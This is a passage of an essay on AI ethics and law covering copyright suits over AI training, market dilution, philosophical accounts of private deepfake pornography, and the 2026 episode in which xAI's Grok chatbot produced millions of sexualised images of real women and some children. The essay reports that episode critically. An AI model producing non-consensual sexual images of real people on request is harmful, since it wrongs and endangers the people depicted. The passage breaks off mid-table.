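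Meta argued that a model's output should count as market harm only if it infringes somebody's copyright. Chhabria disagreed, because copyright is meant to preserve the incentive to create, and lost sales weaken that incentive whether or not the rival book is a copy. He conceded that market dilution had rarely mattered in earlier cases, but those cases usually compared an original with a single later work, whose indirect effect on sales was too small to worry about, while a language model can generate millions of works.

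Chhabria also considered a professor who copies a book for one student, and named two differences from Meta's case. One is that a model learns by predicting a missing word, adjusting itself according to whether the guess was right, and repeating this billions or trillions of times. This difference does not seem to matter morally, since a student who learned to write by covering up words and guessing them would owe authors no more than one who read normally.

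The other difference is scale, which helped Meta here. The professor teaches one person, while Meta built a tool that anyone can use to write, so its copying could increase creative expression far more than teaching individuals does. The large number of new works counted in Meta's favour under the first factor but were a risk to it under the fourth, because a new book can please its readers and still take sales from another author.

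Chhabria is right that the comparison with schoolchildren leaves out how fast a model can write, which matters to the market. Schools teach millions of children, as Alsup's defenders could point out, but each child would still need months to write a novel, and those who did would be among the authors whom copyright is supposed to encourage. A child who could write ten thousand publishable novels overnight would give novelists much the same reason to worry as Claude does, and few novelists would worry about a model that could write only one a year. Alsup may still be right that the law should not protect authors from competition from such fast writing.

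Meta won anyway. The plaintiffs relied mainly on two other harms. They said Llama could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from them. They also said they had lost the chance to sell licences for AI training. Chhabria rejected that argument as circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee for that use, so counting the lost fee as harm would let owners win every time.

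The plaintiffs barely mentioned dilution. They gave no evidence that Llama could write books that would compete with theirs, or of how many sales such books would take. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on sales of their books, or of others in the training data, shortly after the release of Llama 3. That is weak evidence about the long run. Chhabria said that his own conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality", and he expected authors with better evidence to win many such cases.

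### Dilution in later cases

Neither judge's ruling binds other courts. In September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, according to the R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026). ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw service. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the use was not fair because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

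Building a direct substitute is a more familiar kind of harm than offering a model whose users write thousands of romance novels. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but that lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in cases that do.

One of those cases is a suit by music publishers against Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, the judge seemed open to the idea that training on lyrics is fair use, and that "mash-up" lyrics produced by Claude might be too (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*). Market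 dilution therefore remained contested in late 2026. A December critique of the theory by the R Street Institute, a think tank, was subtitled "Competition Is Not Infringement", which is close to Alsup's view.

### A thousand times the harm, or a different harm

Scale can matter in two ways, and the schoolchildren dispute involves only one of them. The simpler way is by multiplying the harm. Suppose each pirated copy of a novel costs its author $2 in royalties. A thousand copies then cost the author $2,000. Pirating a thousand copies is a more serious wrong than pirating one, but it is the same kind of wrong.

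In other cases, many acts together have an effect that no single act has. In a hypothetical genre, 500 novelists each publish one book a year. Readers buy a million copies a year, spread evenly over the books on offer, so each book sells 2,000. A novelist who sells fewer than 1,500 cannot afford to continue. People then start publishing AI-written novels that sell as well as the others, while total sales stay the same.

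| AI novels a year | Copies sold of each book | Effect on the 500 novelists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | All continue |
| 1 | 1,996 | All continue |
| 100 | 1,667 | All continue |
| 1,000 | 667 | Eventually all give up |

Each novelist loses four sales to the first AI novel, and nobody is put out of work. With a thousand AI novels, human writing in the genre ends, because even if some novelists give up before others, the last one left would sell only 999 copies. This harm is different in kind from the lost sales caused by the first AI novel, so it can't be calculated by multiplying those losses by a thousand.

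Real markets are more complicated than this example. Readers have favourite authors, some people write without hope of payment, and cheap books may attract new readers. The example shows how dilution could happen, but showing that it is happening would require the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* failed to provide.

It also depends on the baseline. Chhabria said that the right comparison is with a world in which language models exist but nobody has trained them on copyrighted books. If a model trained only on books whose copyright has expired would have led to 900 AI novels a year, every novelist in the example would have given up anyway, so training on their work made no difference. If it would have led to only 100, they would all have carried on. Chhabria thought that a model trained without copyrighted books would probably write much worse, but the plaintiffs in his case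 offered no evidence on this.

Destroying a market is not always wrong. Refrigerators ruined the trade in natural ice, and their manufacturers owed the ice sellers nothing. Novelists can reply that those manufacturers didn't use the ice sellers' work, whereas language models write better because their developers used the novelists' books. Chhabria relied on a similar difference when Meta cited older cases about video games. The companies in those cases had copied a rival's code to learn how to make compatible products, and had not benefited from anything creative in it.

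### Following one trip and recording them all

The second way scale can matter is familiar from American law on police surveillance, where it arose without AI. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed police to use a radio beeper without a warrant to follow a suspect on a single journey, because anyone on the road could have watched the same car go by.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers had attached a tracking device to a Jeep and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. For the majority, it was a search because officers had physically attached the device. But five justices, in two separate opinions, thought that tracking someone for so long could invade privacy even if following one trip would not.

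In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police used phone company records, rather than an attached tracking device, to place Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, at 12,898 points over 127 days. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that obtaining a week or more of such records is a search, which generally requires a warrant.

One drive to a hospital reveals very little, since the driver may be visiting a friend, but a drive there every Tuesday for two months suggests a course of treatment. Only the trips taken together reveal this private information, just as only many AI novels together could make a genre collapse. New technology also made the pattern easy to collect. Following someone for a month used to take a team of officers, so police seldom did it.

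Some lawyers object that a series of acts cannot be wrong if each act is permissible by itself. If police may follow a car on Monday and again on Tuesday, it seems odd that they should need a warrant because they have done it 28 times. The law professor Orin Kerr has argued that courts should keep judging each step by itself, as they traditionally have. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion in *Jones*, complained that nobody had explained why four weeks was clearly too long.

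The objection relies on the additive assumption that Kagan criticised, which implies that recording 28 trips must be harmless if recording each one is. Recording one Tuesday's trip is harmless only as long as nobody can compare it with trips from other Tuesdays. An officer who orders a month of tracking also makes one decision about the whole month, and that decision can be wrong even if an order to follow the car for a day would not have been.

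Scalia's complaint about drawing the line is harder to answer. Nothing special happens on the seventh day of tracking, and in the example above the 167th AI novel takes sales below 1,500 only because of the numbers chosen. Any precise limit will be partly arbitrary, but so is a speed limit, and driving fast is still more dangerous than driving slowly.

### Who faces the total

The objection is stronger when nobody decides the total output. Suppose a thousand hobbyists, unknown to each other, each publish one AI novel. The novelists lose their living, yet each hobbyist took at most four sales from each novelist. It would be harsh to blame any one hobbyist for the collapse, though philosophers disagree about whether tiny contributions to a shared harm are wrong. The same goes for someone who makes one picture for a birthday card. A user who uploads three hundred AI novels under false names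 has less excuse.

The provider is in a different position. Anthropic argued in the lyrics case that users, not the company, cause any lyrics that Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). This argument has some force for a single output, because a user who asks for the words of a famous song knows what they are asking for, and Claude would not have produced them otherwise. It is much weaker for all the outputs taken together. The company, not any user, chose the training data and decided how many people could use the model, and it can see how they use it. The same is true of X and the images that Grok made in bulk.

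This means that the provider cannot defend itself by pointing out how little each user did. It does not show that the provider has acted wrongly, because the total includes benefits as well as losses, and a provider that foresees some lost sales may reasonably think the benefits are greater.

Lawmakers and judges also have to consider the total effect, because a rule applies to everyone. Under the fourth fair-use factor, courts consider what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. Alsup applied this factor to Anthropic's pirated library. The company had argued that the effect of one unbought book was too small to consider. He replied that the court had to ask what would happen if the law allowed anyone to steal books they could have bought, and noted that Anthropic itself had said this would destroy the publishing market.

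So Alsup was willing to add up small losses too. He counts sales lost to unpaid copies, while Chhabria also counts sales lost to competing books that a model helped to write. Even if Chhabria is right to count those, the result need not be a ban. He pointed out that a developer who loses on fair use can usually carry on by paying for a licence, and he dismissed as "nonsense" the suggestion that having to pay would halt the technology.

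### Copying without consent

Artists often complain that companies copied their work without asking, and this complaint doesn't depend on scale. Suppose a company trains a model on an illustrator's pictures and then abandons it before anyone uses it. The illustrator has lost no sales but may still object. A company could also train a model only on old pictures and on work by artists who agreed to take part and were paid, and the model could still ruin the market for illustration. Illustrators could then complain about scale but not about consent.

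*Bartz* comes close to a matched pair on one part of this complaint. Anthropic both pirated and bought several of the same books, and it could learn the same things from either copy, but Alsup still judged the two libraries differently. The student comparison supports him here, because a student who is allowed to learn from a novel is still not allowed to steal it from a shop, and paying for another copy later does not undo the theft.

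Chhabria instead treated Meta's downloads as a step in training that shared its transformative purpose. He said that calling them piracy from the outset assumes the answer to the question that fair use is meant to decide. The judges disagreed partly because the facts differed. Anthropic kept pirated books that it had decided never to train on, whereas Chhabria saw no evidence that Meta had downloaded books for anything other than training. But Alsup's approach fits ordinary moral thinking better, since a good purpose seldom excuses taking something that one could have bought.

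A broader complaint is that developers need permission even for books they have bought. When Anthropic bought second-hand copies, the authors received nothing and had no say, but the same is true when a student buys a second-hand book. Artists' permission matters only if they are entitled to control what others learn from their work, which is disputed. Both judges held that American law does not entitle authors to the market for training licences when the training is a transformative use.

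Artists might answer that consent depends on what people could expect. An illustrator who put a portfolio online in 2010 knew that students would study it, and accepted that by posting it. Hardly any illustrators then expected a company to train an image generator on their work. This explains why many artists feel wronged, but the argument is incomplete, because people who publish things cannot foresee every use of them, and they are not entitled to forbid a use just because it is unexpected. Artists can strengthen the argument by adding that this use may destroy the illustrator's living, but then it relies on scale again.

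Getting permission is difficult in practice. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but found that individual authors usually held the rights, and only one publisher quoted a price. It gave up on licensing after confirming that a pirate library already had most of the books certain publishers could offer. Chhabria predicted that publishers and developers would find ways to license books in bulk if the law required it. Payment would help authors who object to losing income, but artists who would have refused at any price would be satisfied only if the law also let them refuse.

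## A private deepfake compared with a fantasy, a drawing and a Photoshop composite

People who appear in photographs may object that someone has used their face to make pornography. Claire Benn's *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (2025) cites a 2019 finding by the security company Deeptrace that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic, and that 99% of those put a woman's face on a porn performer.

Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a real person for private use can defend it with a tool-neutrality argument. People have always had sexual fantasies about real people, and some have written them down, drawn them, or pasted a face onto a naked body in Photoshop. If all of that is acceptable, the argument goes, so is a deepfake, which only looks more real. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the added realism makes a moral difference.

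### The pervert's dilemma

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman described a case that leaves out the obvious harms. A posts a video of herself online. B, who knows she would disapprove, uses it to make a realistic pornographic video with her face. Öhman adds two conditions:

- (i) A can never find out about the pornographic video.
- (ii) Nobody can distribute it to anyone else.

He believes that most people would still think B had done something wrong, though he admits he has no data on this. Yet few people would condemn B for a mere fantasy about A. Öhman calls the conflict the "pervert's dilemma", a name that John Danaher's *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (2020) criticises because it suggests that the fantasy is perverted too. It consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

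1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their explicit consent is morally impermissible.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their explicit consent is normally permissible.
3. Under conditions (i) and (ii), there is no morally relevant difference between the two.

Öhman supports the third claim by dismissing some likely differences between a deepfake and a fantasy. A deepfake may take more work, but effort doesn't make an elaborate fantasy wrong, and people would still object to a deepfake that took one click. A deepfake also exists outside B's head, but Öhman thinks this matters only because other people might see it, which condition (ii) rules out.

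His solution uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of a "level of abstraction", which is a choice about which features of a thing to consider. The right choice depends on why someone is asking. If a hospital has become a school, it is still the same building for someone who wants directions, but not for someone who needs a doctor. Öhman says that if we consider only A and B as individuals, the third claim is true and the deepfake is no worse than the fantasy. If we also consider society, we see that deepfake pornography, unlike fantasising, is a practice in which mostly men make and watch videos of women, and that it helps to reduce women to sexual objects. The practice of making deepfakes is therefore wrong, even though removing any one video would make almost no difference.

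This explains why someone might condemn deepfake pornography in general, but Benn objects that accounts like Öhman's concern harm to women as a group and cannot explain how B wrongs A, the person in the video. James Ravi Kirkpatrick's *Deepfakes at face value* (2026) adds that if A were a rich, white, heterosexual man, most people would still think B had wronged him, even though the oppression of women could not explain that wrong.

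Danaher has two further objections to Öhman's argument. First, it is close to a familiar feminist critique of all pornography, so it might count against drawings too. Second, whether deepfakes help to oppress women also depends on how people share them and use them as weapons, and under condition (ii) nobody shares this one. The second objection seems decisive, because a video that only B will ever see contributes about as little to a social practice as B's fantasy does. An AI-written novel, by contrast, contributes to the collapse of a market because readers buy it.

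### What changes between a fantasy and a deepfake

Between a fantasy and a deepfake lie several other ways of representing the same scene. They differ in realism and in three other respects.

| What B makes | How real it looks | Link to A's photograph | How long it lasts | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | As vivid as B's imagination | B may have looked at one | Until B forgets it | It cannot leak |
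| Written description | There is nothing to see | None needed | As long as B keeps it | Readers learn what B imagined |
| Drawing | Depends on B's skill | B may have copied one by eye | As long as B keeps it | Most viewers realise that B made it up |
| Photoshop composite | From crude to convincing | Contains part of one | As long as B keeps it | Some viewers may believe it |
| Deepfake | Often convincing, and may move and speak | Software computes new images from one or more | As long as B keeps it | Many viewers may believe it |

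Writing a fantasy down creates a permanent record that somebody might find. But if nobody ever finds it, a diary entry about a colleague seems little worse than the fantasy it records. So permanence seems to matter mainly because it gives other people time to find the record.

A drawing adds a likeness that anyone who knows A might recognise. A composite also uses a photograph, which a camera made from light that came off A's face. That link to A is, if anything, looser in a deepfake, since a composite may contain an exact copy of her face, while deepfake software generates a new one. But a deepfake can move and speak, usually looks more real, and takes less skill to make.

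Realism and the link to a photograph usually go together, but an image can have one without the other. A gifted artist could draw A from memory so well that the picture passed for a photograph, while a clumsy composite might contain A's photographed face and fool nobody. Öhman considers a man who draws highly realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen that day and then perhaps destroys the drawings. He leaves open whether this is wrong or just a bit creepy, and says the answer depends on whether such drawing is a common means of oppressing women, which he doubts. An account of what is wrong with deepfakes should explain whether the gifted artist or the clumsy editor does worse, and why.

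### Harm and the chance of a leak

The simplest account is that a deepfake is wrong when it harms someone. The person shown may suffer distress, lose a job or face blackmail. Under Öhman's conditions none of this can happen to A, so a purely harm-based account implies that B does nothing wrong. Danaher doubts that any real deepfake is impossible to share. He isn't sure how he would judge one that was, but suspects he would find it less troubling.

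Real private deepfakes do not meet the conditions, because a file can always get out. If the chance of a leak were 1% a year, the chance of at least one leak within 20 years would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The more realistic the image, the worse a leak would be. A stick figure with A's name under it would mostly embarrass B, whereas a convincing video could get A fired. B gets the pleasure, while A bears most of the risk without having agreed to it. That is enough to make most actual private deepfakes wrong, even if B intends to keep the file secret.

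This reasoning also supports a rule against making private deepfakes. A legislature doesn't have to decide whether B acts wrongly in Öhman's case, because no court could verify that a video was impossible to discover or share.

The risk of a leak gives no reason to treat Photoshop differently. If a composite and a deepfake are equally convincing and equally likely to leak, they expose A to the same risk. The gifted artist's drawing does too, if viewers would mistake it for a photograph. The clumsy composite is less dangerous. On this account, fidelity matters a great deal, but only because other people may see the picture.

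### Tampering with how others see someone

The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins also focus on what other people see, but their argument does not rely on harmful results. They argue that people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity, roughly who they are in the eyes of others. The right protects a person's interest in shaping their own relationships. Distributing a deliberately false representation of someone without their consent violates this right if the falsehood is socially significant. A popular clip that replaces Tobey Maguire's face with Jim Carrey's in a dull scene from *Spider-Man* does not violate it, because the clip does not affect Carrey's social identity.

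In their view, the violation is worse when the depiction is more realistic. They say that a convincing video has high "phenomenal immediacy", meaning that a viewer finds it hard to doubt. Distributing a lifelike three-dimensional simulation, like those on the Holodeck in *Star Trek*, would be worse still. A written story or a drawing can violate the same right, but is easier to doubt.

Story and Jenkins therefore draw the main moral distinction between keeping a representation private and distributing it. Kirkpatrick quotes their conclusion that it is "not obvious" that someone who guards a deepfake for their own use does anything inherently wrong. B's video might change how B behaves towards A, and Story and Jenkins think this often gives B a reason not to make it. But a fantasy could have the same effect, and B can make the video or have the fantasy without intending to alter A's social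 identity.

Kirkpatrick raises a difficulty for accounts based on false representations, even when people distribute the deepfake. In Kirkpatrick's example, a porn actor has performed a scene in a film that is widely available with the actor's consent. Someone hires a body double to repeat the scene frame by frame, puts the actor's face on the double and publishes the result. The new video shows only what the actor really did in the original film. Kirkpatrick thinks the actor still has a complaint, which such accounts have trouble explaining. Story and Jenkins could answer that the video gives the false impression that it is a recording of the actor, but that impression hardly changes who other people take the actor to be.

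### Consent and the use of a photograph

Benn argues that B wrongs A as soon as B makes the video. Pornography of someone requires their consent, which is separate from consent to sex. If the owner of a rented flat uses a hidden camera to film guests having sex, the owner wrongs them even though they consented to the sex. Benn then identifies two connections that make a picture a picture *of* someone.

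Two features bear on whether an image is of a particular person. One is that the person is identifiable. The other is what Benn calls a material connection, which a photograph has because it records light from the person. A blurred photograph of your feet is still a photograph of you, even if nobody could tell. Resemblance without any connection may not be enough. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose tracks in the sand happen to look like Winston Churchill, and held that the ant had not drawn him.

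Editing a photograph does not necessarily break the material connection. Photographers were combining negatives in the 1850s, and Victorian portrait studios routinely removed wrinkles and slimmed waists. Some phone apps apply a filter before the user takes the picture, so no unedited original exists. Benn argues that if an intimate photograph still requires consent after a filter is added, there is no sharp boundary at which further editing would remove that requirement. But the connection can eventually weaken. If B takes a single pixel from A's photograph to choose a skin colour, A's consent is perhaps unnecessary. Benn does not say exactly where the limit falls.

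This is the clearest argument for judging Photoshop composites and deepfakes alike. It also covers the clumsy composite, which still contains A's face, but it applies less clearly to the gifted artist's drawing. Benn says that using someone's likeness for pornography requires consent, and thinks the argument can extend to synthetic images meant to be recognisable. But Benn does not settle whether intending to depict a person is enough when nobody has used a photograph.

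The argument does not fully explain why B needs permission. Unlike a hidden camera, which reveals what the guests did in private, a deepfake reveals nothing that A did. Benn accepts that it does not invade her privacy, because the violation is only simulated. B may look at A's photograph and fantasise without asking her, so Benn needs some further reason why making a picture is different. In a 2023 talk called *Digital marionettes*, Story denied that the unauthorised use of a likeness is the fundamental problem even when people spread deepfakes.

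In *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* (2026), Joona Räsänen raises a related objection by comparing two matched cases, as Rachels did for killing and letting die. Alex makes a sexual deepfake of Bella and shares it online. Charlie makes and shares a non-sexual one of Diane. Neither woman consented, but what Alex does seems much worse, so a lack of consent cannot be the whole explanation. Räsänen infers that the difference must come from something special about sex. But he argues that if sex is special, it is hard to accept people selling sexual videos of themselves on the subscription site OnlyFans. Denying that sex is special, he argues, makes it hard to explain why sexual deepfakes are worse than others.

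The first step is sound, but the dilemma is avoidable. A lack of consent may matter more for some things than for others if moral factors interact as Kagan described. Reading someone's diary without asking is a serious wrong, whereas borrowing their pen without asking is a trivial one. That doesn't make it wrong for people to publish their own diaries. A diary is special because its owner gets to decide who reads it, and sexual images of a person may be special in the same way. Räsänen would reasonably ask why control over sexual matters is so important, but the answer need not be that sex ought to stay private.

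### Authority over one's own face

Kirkpatrick tries to supply the missing reason. Some acts seem to wrong a person without harming them. If a stranger walks through your house while you are out and leaves no trace, they wrong you, because you are entitled to decide who comes in. Kirkpatrick argues that people have a similar authority over their faces and voices, and that B violates it by using A's face to create a performance she never gave.

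An analogy with forgery supports this. A owes B £50. B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. B receives only what A owed, but still wrongs A by taking a decision that was A's to make. Kirkpatrick thinks that B would wrong A even if B died before cashing the cheque.

But the example includes more than a forgery, because B also steals the chequebook. It would match the private deepfake more closely if B copied A's signature onto scrap paper that nobody could ever find or use. Some people will still think that B has wronged A, but many will find the copying harmless, so the analogy doesn't settle the dispute. Kirkpatrick acknowledges a "genuine intuition stalemate" about private deepfakes, and aims to explain the wrong to people who already believe there is one.

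The account also has to avoid forbidding too much. Kirkpatrick wants to let people show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, paint a celebrity from a photograph, draw a rude caricature of a politician, or use a yearbook picture as a stimulus for a fantasy. A painter uses their own skill to interpret the subject, whereas deepfake software processes the subject's actual features to simulate their presence. A fantasy stays in the mind, where other people have no authority. The account therefore draws the line between a drawing and a deepfake, and permits the gifted artist's picture unless something else is wrong with it.

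Kirkpatrick does not say where a Photoshop composite belongs. Suppose two people make exactly the same picture of A, one by spending six hours cutting out her face and blending it onto another body, the other by letting software do it in a minute. A has as much reason to object to the first picture as to the second, though an objection specifically to the use of an algorithm might not cover the first. Kirkpatrick applies the same general idea of authority to secret filming and to sharing intimate photographs without permission, neither of which needs AI, so it would be natural to extend it to composites.

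### Where the accounts draw the line

| Account | Is the deepfake wrong under Öhman's conditions? | Where the line falls | Does it separate Photoshop from a deepfake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Öhman | Not by itself, though the practice is | Between practices that help to oppress women and those that do not | Only if composites play a smaller part in oppression |
| Harm-based | No | No sharp line; realism and the chance of a leak make things worse | Not if they are equally convincing |
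| Story and Jenkins | Perhaps not | Between keeping something private and distributing it | No, but the more convincing one is worse |
| Benn | Yes | Between pornography that uses a person's photograph or likeness and pornography that does not | No |
| Kirkpatrick | Yes | Between interpreting a person and simulating them | Unclear |

Öhman, Story and Jenkins, and Danaher thus all allow that the fully private video may not be wrong in itself. The main evidence against this view is the intuition that B has done something wrong, which may be unreliable. People who have heard of many leaked videos may be unable to accept, even for the sake of argument, that this one can never leak. They may also be judging B's character. B knew that A would disapprove and went ahead for pleasure, which shows little respect for her, but B could show the same disrespect by drawing her.

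None of the accounts gives a convincing reason to treat a realistic Photoshop composite more leniently than an equally realistic deepfake, so the people who compare the two are right to that extent. But the comparison excuses the deepfake only if the composite was acceptable, which is premise 1 of the tool-neutrality argument. Someone who secretly makes a convincing pornographic composite of a colleague has done what critics of deepfakes object to. The comparison with a fantasy helps the defender more, because hardly anyone thinks fantasies are wrong, but it is weaker because a fantasy cannot leak and does not use anyone's photograph in the relevant sense.

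### When viewers believe what they see

B, who made the video, knows that A never did what it shows. When viewers don't know this, fidelity also matters because a convincing fake can give them false beliefs, making them victims along with the person shown. Flattery and Miller (2024) point out in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* that whether a deepfake is honest doesn't settle whether it is permissible. A pornographic video that opens with the words "this is fake" deceives nobody but may still wrong the woman in it.

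Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that convincing fakes could also damage knowledge more widely. Most of what people know comes from testimony, or what others tell them, and recordings act as a "backstop" that helps keep testimony honest. Sometimes a recording directly corrects a lie. In 2018 a senior Japanese official, Junichi Fukuda, denied sexually harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone. He said he could not tell whether the voice was his, but the public did not believe him, and he soon resigned.

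Rini thinks the possibility that a recording exists does more good than playing one, because people who know they may have been recorded have a reason to be truthful and careful. In 2017 President Trump warned James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, that he had better hope there were no "tapes" of their conversations. No tapes appeared, and many observers concluded that Comey was probably telling the truth, since he must have known that tapes might emerge. If convincing fakes become common, however, viewers will have to trust whoever supplies a video, which will make it another piece of testimony instead of an independent check.

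The philosopher Don Fallis has a related worry. He told Axios for *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that if videos are cheap and easy to fake, they will be "no more probative, than a drawing". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a convincing video of bribe-taking turns up for half of all guilty officials but only one innocent official in a thousand. Such a video is 500 times as likely to turn up for a guilty official as for an innocent one. If forgers start producing one for every tenth innocent official, it is only five times as likely. The video looks just as real but is much weaker evidence. Realism persuades people only while realistic pictures are usually genuine, so it becomes less useful to forgers as they rely on it more.

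Joshua Habgood-Coote's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) replies that Rini overstates how independent recordings ever were. In his view, a photograph is trustworthy mainly because photographers, editors and publishers follow shared norms and punish those who break them. Photographs have been easy to alter for decades, and people still rely on them. Deepfakes break these norms, as misleading edits and false captions do, so they make an imperfect practice somewhat worse without changing its basic nature.

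Habgood-Coote supports this with the history of faked photographs. In 1871 the Paris photographer Eugène Appert staged atrocities by the revolutionary Commune with actors, then replaced their heads in the photographs with those of real Communards. In the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic* printed faked scenes from current events, often with sexualised pictures of women. The editor of a photography magazine said in 1898 that "everybody fakes". Newspaper photography became more reliable largely because photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and began to use "faker" as an insult. Habgood-Coote concludes that anyone who thinks deepfakes will destroy knowledge from recordings should think that earlier fakes had already destroyed it.

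This is a good reply to the claim that deepfakes are unprecedented, but it gives less reassurance about how much harm they will do. Habgood-Coote also argued that convincing deepfakes took considerable skill. That argument is weaker now, since by 2026 users of X could alter a stranger's photograph by asking Grok, whereas Appert needed a studio and actors. Professional norms work on people who have an employer and a reputation to lose, so they do little to restrain anonymous users, though they can still help viewers who get their news from publishers that check their footage. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, similarly argues that deepfakes' power to do major political harm is highly conditional in countries with sophisticated mass media.

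### Whether a label removes the objection

In *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace tested whether a clear label solves the problem with deepfakes, as it would if the only problem were deception. In the main one of their three studies, they asked a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos, and varied whether the videos were pornographic and whether they were labeled as fictional.

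Participants rated pornographic deepfakes made without consent as extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted criminal penalties for their makers. Labeling deepfakes as fake made non-pornographic ones seem substantially less wrong, but did not make pornographic ones seem less wrong. The labeled and unlabeled versions are close to a matched pair, since the label changes what viewers believe without changing the images. The result suggests that people object to non-pornographic deepfakes, such as fake political speeches, largely because they mislead, and to fake pornography largely for some other reason. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, likewise says that the central harm of deepfake pornography is not that it deceives viewers.

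In another of the studies, participants judged making and spreading pornographic deepfakes to be as harmful as spreading real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Kugler and Pace also found that people see a defamatory deepfake as more harmful than a defamatory written story. This fits the idea that fidelity matters, but a video is both more vivid and more believable than a text, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

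The accounts of private deepfakes differ on why labelling one as fake does not excuse it. Kirkpatrick says that a disclaimer does not excuse a deepfake, just as admitting to a forgery does not excuse the forgery. Story and Jenkins can say that a viewer who knows a video is fake may still find it hard to see the person in the same way afterwards. Someone who holds a harm-based account can point out that a label may disappear when the file is copied. We cannot tell from the surveys which explanation is right, and they measure people's opinions, which may be mistaken.

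B's private video is in effect labelled as fake, because its only viewer knows that it is. B might offer this as an excuse, but most of the Americans surveyed would probably not accept it. The surveys don't show, however, whether those Americans would forgive B for a video that nobody else could ever see.

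## Grok's undressed images and the comparison with a pen

The chatbot Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, often as replies to the people they showed, whereas philosophers who discuss private deepfakes imagine that only the maker will ever see them. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. On 29 December 2025 it switched on a feature that let users alter a photograph by describing the change they wanted, according to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*. Users soon began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs other people had posted, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

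### How many images

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours in early January. About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). One day is a short sample, but at that rate Grok would have posted about 1.4 million such images in nine days, not far from what others found over a longer period.

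Conger and colleagues estimated in the *New York Times* that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women between 31 December and 8 January. It posted more than 4.4 million images in all during those nine days. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of them, one to find pictures of women and the other to find sexual pictures, and then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts were probably sexualised images of women.

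The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It judged about 65% of them sexualised, which implies that Grok made some three million such images, including pictures of men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

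The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its figure for children may include images that are legal in some places. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, which the method doesn't support. Neither method could establish who had consented. Musk's picture of himself wronged nobody, and some other users presumably also asked for pictures of themselves. The estimates therefore show that the problem was enormous, but not how many people Grok's users wronged.

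### What the pen comparison gets right

The designer known as DogeDesigner wrote on X that blaming Grok for inappropriate pictures was "like blaming a pen" for writing something bad. Musk amplified the post by replying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X's safety account then issued nearly the same statement, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported. Another defence was that the problem was old and only the tool was new, which is almost the simplest form of the tool-neutrality argument.

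DogeDesigner was right about the users. Someone who asks Grok to undress a classmate chooses the victim and what to do to her. The picture wrongs the classmate because it shows her undressed without her agreement, and the user decided on that. The user controls few of the other details, which is a reason to give less credit, as it was with Jason Allen's gowns, but the user's blame doesn't depend on those details. A person can therefore deserve almost no credit for how an image looks and still deserve nearly as much blame for making it as a skilled forger would.

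The provider can still be to blame, because holding one party responsible does not make another less responsible. When one man robs a bank and another drives the getaway car, the judge does not split a single sentence between them. Musk's reply to DogeDesigner would be fair as a statement about users, but it does not address xAI's responsibility. In *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, Salvaggio (2026) reads the company's response as implying that Grok is a neutral tool and that users are responsible for everything it produces.

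### Pen, Photoshop and Grok

Whether xAI shares the blame depends on how closely Grok resembles a pen. Photoshop is a useful third case, because people have used it to make fake nudes for decades and few people blame its maker, Adobe.

| | A pen | Photoshop on a home computer | Grok on X in early January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
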